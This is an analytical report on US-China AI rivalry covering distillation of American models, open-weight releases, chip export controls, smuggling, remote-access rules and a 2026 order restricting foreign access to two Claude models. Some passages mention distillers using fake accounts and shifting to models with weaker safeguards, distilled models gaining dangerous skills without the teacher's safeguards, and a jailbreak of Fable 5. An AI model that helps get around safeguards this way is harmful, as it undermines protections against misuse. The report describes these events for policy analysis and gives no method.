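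In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling this practice, known as distillation, the "core" of the companies' strategy. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April memorandum in which Kratsios was more modest, writing that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals.

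Moonshot denies the charge. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the accusations and said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation of its statement by the Georgetown research centre CSET. In the Chinese state media article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as a buyer of recorded conversations with Claude.

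None of these replies addresses the account records that Anthropic says it traced to particular companies. It is fair to point out that distillation is widely used, but that doesn't answer the allegation of fake accounts. The accusations also help Anthropic's case for export controls, however. Anthropic argues that Chinese progress looks like evidence against the controls only because observers don't see the distillation.

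It is harder to tell how much distillation contributed. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". The volume of data supports him. Moonshot pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. If each of the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of K2's pre-training data. Moonshot had to get most of its training data, and its network design, from somewhere other than Claude.

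A small amount of data can still make a large difference in post-training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, models made significant gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It says models also gained dangerous biological or hacking skills, even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects, and did not inherit the teacher model's safeguards.

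The Chinese companies appear to have relied on distillation. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters in November that safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, and had slowed Moonshot. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits the data volumes. Chinese developers build the base model themselves and get substantial help finishing it.

Anthropic tries to slow distillation by spotting suspicious patterns of requests, banning linked accounts, checking identities and hiding Claude's reasoning. These measures have an effect, but partly by shifting distillation to other models. Z.ai gave up on Fable and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff judged the safeguards weaker. Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta, according to one of Reuters' sources. If only some American companies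 adopt such defences, the main effect will be to change which companies' models are distilled.

A government crackdown would also have to deal with the grey market that Uren (2026) describes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Resellers offer American AI to students, programmers and companies in China, often at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. They keep prices low partly by selling records of their customers' conversations to Chinese AI developers. Ordinary customers pay for the fake accounts, and the training data is a by-product. Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. He thinks penalties against particular companies are more promising, but doubts that Washington will risk its wider relations with Beijing to impose them.

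### Open weights, publications and people

A developer who downloads a model's weights can improve the model without first paying to train it. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions that others had adapted from them. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on public tests, with the largest gains among small models. A government that tests an open model on its release day may therefore underestimate what people will be able to do with it a year later.

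Open-weight models at first spread capability largely from the United States outwards, as when Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023. The leading open models are now Chinese, so those who benefit most are countries behind China and any American company that wants a cheap model to build on. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration defended open-weight models in the same week it accused Moonshot of distillation.

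Chinese companies have several reasons to give their weights away. Chan said it wins users around the world. After K3's release, Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and former government adviser, argued that the companies lack the chips to serve many customers themselves and that few people would pay for a Chinese model that is behind the frontier. If he is right, open release is partly an accidental result of American export controls. OpenAI sells closed models and competes with these companies on price, but the chip shortage Ball describes is real.

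Chinese government policy also favors openness. The policy documents that Jin and colleagues reviewed link it with attracting developers, setting technical standards and depending less on foreign technology. China's current enthusiasm cannot be purely a response to the controls, because its 2021 five-year plan already promoted open source. The commercial reasons for openness may weaken as a company approaches the frontier and has something people will pay for. Alibaba, which released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family, kept Qwen 4 closed.

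Jin and colleagues tried to measure whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied, or "forked", software projects into their own accounts in the weeks around four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. The events were the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chipmaking, and three export-control rules. Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 a week per project among developers classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference is about one extra fork of each project every eight weeks.

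The result is suggestive at best, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. They inferred each developer's country from the time of day, counting all activity up to hour 17 as Chinese and all later activity as American. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" hours include the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. The events also coincided with other news, such as DeepSeek's release of V3 within four weeks of the December 2024 rule. A strong new Chinese model could have sent developers to GitHub even without the rule.

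The researchers also found that American and Chinese scientists mentioned Chinese open models at similar rates in their papers, but American patents hardly mentioned them. They suspect that American companies use the models without disclosing it, though the lack of mentions is equally consistent with companies avoiding Chinese models in commercial products.

Published research spreads algorithms even when nobody releases weights. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency gains at the leading companies now spread mainly when employees change jobs. Moonshot, by contrast, has published its changes to the attention mechanism and contributed code for running K3 to a public software project. American laboratories can read this work, so some knowledge now flows to the leading country.

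People also carry knowledge across borders. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Russ Salakhutdinov, a former director of AI research at Apple, who publicly congratulated him on K3 (Fortune, 2026). One career doesn't show how much capability spreads this way, but it illustrates why the channel is hard to close. Yang's training was open academic work, and a country that turned such students away would also lose those who would have stayed.

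### Speed and dependence

The earlier example shows roughly how much copying could shorten the lag. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, working alone, would be 22 months behind. If copying the leader's outputs halved the cost of reaching the same level, the lag would fall to about 15 months. For the lag to fall to three months, copying and better engineering together would have to cut the follower's costs more than sevenfold.

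But copying only saves money on things the leader has already done. It can bring a company close to the leader, but the company needs its own research to go further. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that works this way speeds up whenever the leader improves and would have less to learn if the leader stopped, which matters to any leader considering a slowdown.

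Chinese developers do have such research, as the designs of V3 and K3 show, so ending distillation completely would probably slow them but not stop them, though nobody knows by how much. The next flagships from Z.ai and Moonshot might have provided a test, since Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder by the autumn of 2026. However, new American limits on renting chips overseas took effect on 19 November. Moonshot's Kimi K4 may now slip to the middle of 2027, and if it does, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the chip limits or the obstacles to distillation caused the delay.

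## Export controls on chips and computing power

American export controls try to keep Chinese laboratories behind by denying them the chips that frontier models need.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, initially justified its chip controls on the grounds that advanced chips help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, partly through AI models trained on those chips. By December 2024 the aims were broader. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes that month's rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

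### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, and TSMC prints the designs onto silicon in Taiwan. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

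Most of these steps happen outside the United States, but nearly every advanced chip factory uses American technology, software or equipment. The US foreign direct product rules apply American export law to goods that foreign factories make with any of these.

The controls cover finished chips and the machines that make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls ASML's EUV systems the most notable equipment on the list. Without them, Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips, such as the 7-nanometre processor in a 2023 Huawei phone, but they have to use older machines that need more steps and waste more silicon.

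### How the rules classify a chip

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and each addition as a separate operation. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest result is used.

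Manufacturers normally advertise operations per second, which already include the factor of 2. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The main limit is 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by only 4 per cent.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
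| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 0.49 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B300 | 14,000 | 4 | 56,000 | 11.7 |

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses total processing performance (TPP) to estimate how much computing power the controls deny Chinese buyers. When the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could export to China, the B300 was 23.6 times as powerful. After the United States approved sales of the H200, the ratio dropped to 3.54.

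Both ratios probably exaggerate the difference for training, because the B300 is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers and most developers have trained their models with longer ones. At 8 bits, the B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, or 2.3 times that of the H200. TPP also doesn't include memory, and Nvidia took advantage of that omission.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

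The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that both scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or faster. Training splits a model across thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so slow connections leave expensive processors idle.

Nvidia's A800 and H800 had basically the same processors as the A100 and H100 but slower connections between chips, so Nvidia could legally sell them in China. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how DeepSeek, which used H800s, reorganised the work among its chips to compensate for the slower connections.

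BIS took about a year to respond, which gave Chinese AI companies time to stock up on Nvidia's modified chips. In its 2023 document, BIS defended the short notice it had given in 2022, arguing that six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

The October 2023 rule dropped the connection speed test, so a chip needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more (National Law Review, 2023). The rule also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was meant to stop buyers from combining several smaller chips to match the total power of a restricted one. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 3.2 or more, and a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needed one if its density was 1.6 or more.

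Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its processor covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. However, the H20 has more memory than the H100, and its memory is faster.

This made the H20 a poor chip for training but a good one for serving users. To generate each word fragment, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Training processes large batches of text at once, so the chip does much more arithmetic with each weight it fetches, and arithmetic speed matters more. A limit on arithmetic speed therefore restricts training more than serving.

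*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that the October 2023 rule did cover the relevant chips, since widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. That seems fair for training, but Chinese companies still had a legal and rather good option for serving users until 2025.

In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues interpret this to mean that China can generally still buy HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, but nothing newer. The rule doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so it didn't affect the H20 and mainly affected Chinese chip designers such as Huawei.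 Chinese memory companies already make HBM2 and have announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026.

### Washington's reversals and Beijing's refusals

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security can impose such a requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which binds one company without a published rule. The administration reversed the decision in July, and later agreed to let sales go ahead in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

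By then Beijing no longer wanted Chinese companies to buy the chip. It told them to stop, citing security concerns, and Nvidia halted production with 700,000 H20s unsold, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much better chip, the H200, for a 25 per cent fee, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

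The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, and that China will receive no more than half the processing power that American customers have from that model of chip. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Military users may not have the chips or use them over a network.

The H200 was a large improvement over the H20 for Chinese companies. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 offered 5.16 times as much processing performance per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200, so a Chinese laboratory could get about twice the compute for its money by buying H200s instead of H20s. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

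The same week the American rule came out, Chinese customs told its agents that H200s could not enter the country, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*. Officials also called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. They gave no reasons, and Reuters' sources could not say whether Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or gain a bargaining position.

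Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that selected companies could buy limited numbers of the chips if they first explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The United States had also licensed more buyers by then, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that hardly any chips had arrived. ByteDance and Tencent received the first ones in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

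By November, about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Chinese officials were expected to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and only for training, because they wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors.

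For most of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the American government to keep the H200 out of China. American controls therefore account for only part of China's compute shortage that year, because Beijing chose the rest.

### Smuggling

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls also assume that, after a chip is sold, somebody can check who is using it, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop restricted companies from getting the same compute over a network. The rules provide no way to do any of this.

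The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, 2025). It drew on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals. A server with eight B200 chips cost $420,000 to $490,000 in China, about 50 per cent more than in the United States. If buyers spent the whole $1 billion on these servers, they got about 17,600 chips, with as much processing power as 40,000 H200s. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted.

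Smuggling on this scale matters to a single laboratory, but it is far below the $100 billion that Amodei thought would be hard for a country to hide.

Prices have since risen. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Higher prices could come from tighter enforcement or from growing demand for AI, which was strong in 2026.

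### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad instead of smuggling them. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this trade to a gap in the October 2023 rule. The rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether renting out the chips counted.

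BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the user. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military use, but it did not ban such training. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted it, but the Trump administration did not enforce the rule.

BIS closed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its terms. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to a Chinese company. The rule treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and applies equally to Macau and other countries under an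 American arms embargo.

The rule also covers access through intermediaries and chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, it needs a licence at that point. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, its supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies to companies that use the chips to train or supply models for Chinese customers. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for an app's users, can be exempt.

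Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the user is an American company that reports monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 214 B300s. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so 760 H100s could repeat it in five months. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the same chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs probably exceeded in 2025. The threshold therefore allows enough computing power for experiments and for training models like those that impressed people in early 2025, but not for pre-training at the frontier.

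A Chinese company could still try to rent just under the limit at many separate sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that sites count together if they share resources or balance workloads, which any large training run would require. Separate sites could serve users or produce training data, so here too the rule restricts training more than serving.

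BIS's authority to do this is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. BIS now says the 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals. In its announcement, BIS also described the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

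### The first reported effects

Operators that were already renting chips to Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS will decide case by case. Existing contracts could therefore continue for now, but some companies reacted at once. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

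Reuters' sources expect delays, according to The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Moonshot would have released Kimi K4 in January 2027 on its usual schedule, but one person familiar with the company now expects it around the middle of the year. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs for training.

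GLM-5.5 was already late before the rule took effect, so the rule cannot have caused the original delay. The estimate for Kimi K4 is better evidence, because Moonshot trains mostly on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. But it is one anonymous person's forecast, and it assumes Moonshot loses all its overseas computing. The delay could be much shorter if BIS grants many licences in February or European data centres stay under the threshold.

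VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, asked two analysts about the delays. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expected obstacles to distillation to have an effect sooner than the loss of rented chips, because they interfere with the post-training used to update existing models. He expected the loss of chips to matter more for flagship models, which need large pre-training runs. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said the effect would differ between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on overseas data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

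### How much compute the controls deny

Export lawyers use the term "foreign availability" for the test of whether a buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere in sufficient quantity. Huawei came close on quality, since its best chip, the Ascend 910C, is only marginally less powerful than Nvidia's H200. But it was far short on quantity. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, and forecasters expected it to fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

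Based on the figures for production capacity, if Nvidia sold nothing to China, the rest of the world would receive chips worth 100 units in 2027 for every 2.2 that Chinese companies made, a ratio of 45 to 1. If Nvidia sold 5 per cent of its output to China, the rest of the world would receive 95 units and China would have 7.2, a ratio of about 13 to 1.

| Share of Nvidia's output going to China | New compute outside China relative to China, 2025 | The same, 2027 |
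|---|---|---|
| None | 19 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 5 per cent | 9 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 10 per cent | 6 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 20 per cent | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

These ratios are rough. They count only one year's production, leave out chips from other American companies such as Google and AMD, and assume Chinese companies cannot use chips outside China, which was untrue while they could rent them freely. But the ratios show that small amounts of trade can greatly change the balance. In 2027, selling China one-twentieth of Nvidia's output would more than triple the country's supply of new compute, the same effect as Huawei and its Chinese competitors more than tripling their production.

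Chinese companies and officials have behaved as though the shortage is real. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Beijing's decision to admit some H200s is stronger evidence, because it went against its policy of self-sufficiency. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to relieve a bottleneck in training frontier models while Chinese chipmakers improved.

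Black-market prices give another way to estimate the effect. If training costs fall at the rate implied by Pilz and colleagues' figures, a laboratory that pays 50 per cent more than the normal price for all its compute falls nearly four months behind one that has the same budget and pays the normal price. A laboratory that pays three times the normal price falls ten months behind. But few Chinese laboratories have paid such prices for more than part of their compute, because they also had older and rented chips.

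### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

The United States tightened its controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024, yet the gap between American and Chinese models did not widen. By Raschka's method, the Chinese models' lag at release roughly halved between DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Supporters of the controls reply that the controls have always had gaps. Chinese laboratories legally bought H800s and then H20s, smuggled in B200s, and rented chips they could not import. Anthropic makes this argument, and the controls hamper its competitors. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could make it even if the controls had no effect, because there will always be some gaps.

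Without controls, Chinese laboratories would have had more chips and would probably have been closer to the frontier, or level with it. A gap of two to four months is therefore consistent with controls having delayed China by a few months, or even a year, but not with the hope that controls alone would keep the most capable AI in one country.

The effects are also delayed because laboratories keep their chips for years after a ban. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on chips that the United States had banned in October 2023. Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, when Moonshot could still rent chips overseas. Models that Chinese laboratories begin training after February 2027 will be the first evidence of the November rule's effect. If no Chinese company released a better downloadable model before July 2027, the lag that Raschka measured in December would grow from three months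 to about ten, though DeepSeek or Alibaba could easily prevent that by releasing one.

Chan and Triolo both think the next important question is whether Chinese laboratories can train leading models on Chinese chips alone. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems for this, and Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can operate reliably throughout a long training run.

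A company can serve users with chips that are poorly suited to training, because it can spread those users across many modest machines. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. Even so, the number of chips limits how many people or AI agents a country's models can serve. If AI becomes more useful and demand keeps growing, China's chip shortage may limit everyday use of AI more than the quality of its best model.

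### Self-sufficiency and retaliation

Nvidia's main objection to export controls is that they encourage China to build the competing hardware they are supposed to prevent. Huang has called the controls a failure for this reason and has argued that the United States should try to win developers worldwide. This argument has some merit. Nvidia's software is a large part of its success, and developers who learn to use Huawei's software instead have less reason to return to Nvidia. Lilly notes in *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* that Nvidia also stands to earn billions of dollars from sales to China.

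One reply is that China was pursuing independence in chips long before October 2022, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records. That reply grew stronger in 2026, when the United States offered China H200 chips and Beijing turned most of them away to protect its own industry. If American sales were enough to keep China dependent, Beijing could not have refused them so easily. Huang could answer that Beijing refused because it had learned from three years of bans not to rely on American suppliers, and that it might have behaved differently in 2021.

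The objection also applies more to controls on chips than to controls on chipmaking machines. When the US bans the export of a chip to China, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei customers and money. But Huawei struggled to make enough chips in 2026, and the controls on lithography machines and memory limit its production. More demand cannot raise its output much until Chinese toolmakers and memory companies catch up. Export controls could therefore slow China for several years and still leave it better supplied, and harder to pressure, in the 2030s. Chan expects roughly this, with a wider gap at first and a less vulnerable China later. That trade is easier to accept for someone who thinks, like Amodei, that the decisive years end by 2030 than for someone who expects a longer contest.

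China can also retaliate, and it answered the early controls by restricting raw materials for chipmaking. Its strongest leverage is that it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. In September 2025 the United States issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths. The two governments then made a deal, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). It has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

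Defenders of the controls can point out that Washington gave up a rule about company ownership but kept its limits on chips. However, Trump approved H200 sales to China a month later, after further trade talks, and nobody outside the negotiations knows how much rare earths influenced the decision. The November 2026 rule suggests that the rare-earth threat has not stopped Washington from tightening its controls again. New mines and refineries in other countries would weaken China's position, but, like chip factories, they take years to build.

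## Export controls on models and on foreign users

A finished model is harder to keep inside a country than a shipment of chips. Its weights are a file that can be copied, and foreigners can use a closed model over the internet without having the file. The United States has tried to restrict both routes. It put export controls on weights in January 2025 but never enforced them, and in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two models already in service, a ban that lasted 18 days.

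### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. It wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with exceptions based on where the buyer was located.

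| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners: 12 European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan | Generally no licence, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules | No licence, if the recipient takes set security measures |
| Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland | A quota for each country, with more for approved data centres | Licence normally refused |
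| China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | Licence normally refused, as before | Licence normally refused |

A country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP of chips in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Its government could double the quota by promising Washington that it would protect the chips. A data-centre company that passed a security review could install up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. BIS set those company limits about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

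The quotas therefore wrote into law a lead of about a year, mostly over friendly countries. China was under older and stricter controls, yet DeepSeek's R1 was only about four months behind the frontier when it came out a week after the rule. An Indian company that obeyed the rule could have ended up further from the frontier than a Chinese company that found ways around it.

The control on weights, classified as 4E091, covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad on chips subject to American export law. On paper, a Chinese company that used Nvidia chips to train a closed model above that threshold would have needed an American licence to send it anywhere.

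BIS included a formula for counting the operations used to train a network with N weights on D word fragments. Running one fragment through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. The total is 6ND, so a network with 500 billion active weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion fragments.

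The count also covered distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A distilled copy of a frontier model could therefore exceed the limit even though its own training took little computing power. A company could still avoid the control by publishing the copy's weights, as Chinese developers usually did.

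### A limit tied to the best open model

BIS did not restrict open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged them weaker than the best closed models, and thought researchers and small companies gained more from them than attackers did. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free to download.

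The exemption tied the licensing threshold to the best open model. BIS would estimate how many operations it would take, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as that one. Closed models trained with fewer operations needed no licence, so if the estimate was 3 × 10^26, an American company could freely export the weights of any closed model below that number. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the scale as floating upwards with each stronger open model.

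In January 2025, tying the American limit to the best open model could look like a concession to American developers such as Meta. By 2026 the best open models were Chinese, so Moonshot or Alibaba could have raised the limit by publishing a stronger one. There is some logic to this, since a control on something rivals already have achieves little. BIS wrote that it expected increasingly powerful foreign models to make controls behind the frontier ineffective. But the control would have protected each American model only until a foreign developer published an equally strong one, which was about three months with the lag that Raschka measured in December 2026.

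The wording of the exemption was also flawed. BIS explained it in terms of capability but defined it by the number of training operations, and efficient open developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. DeepSeek V3 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If an open model had matched the closed frontier with that little compute, the exemption would have covered only closed models below 4 × 10^24, which needed no licence anyway. American companies would then have needed licences to export weights no better than those anyone could download for free. BIS could have fixed this, and it said it would consider better measures of capability than training compute.

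In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out that the text would remain in the regulations until BIS published a formal notice. In mid-2026, Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that no successor framework had followed.

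### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next control applied to one company. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. It lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5, which it gave to a much smaller group.

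On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied to foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards.

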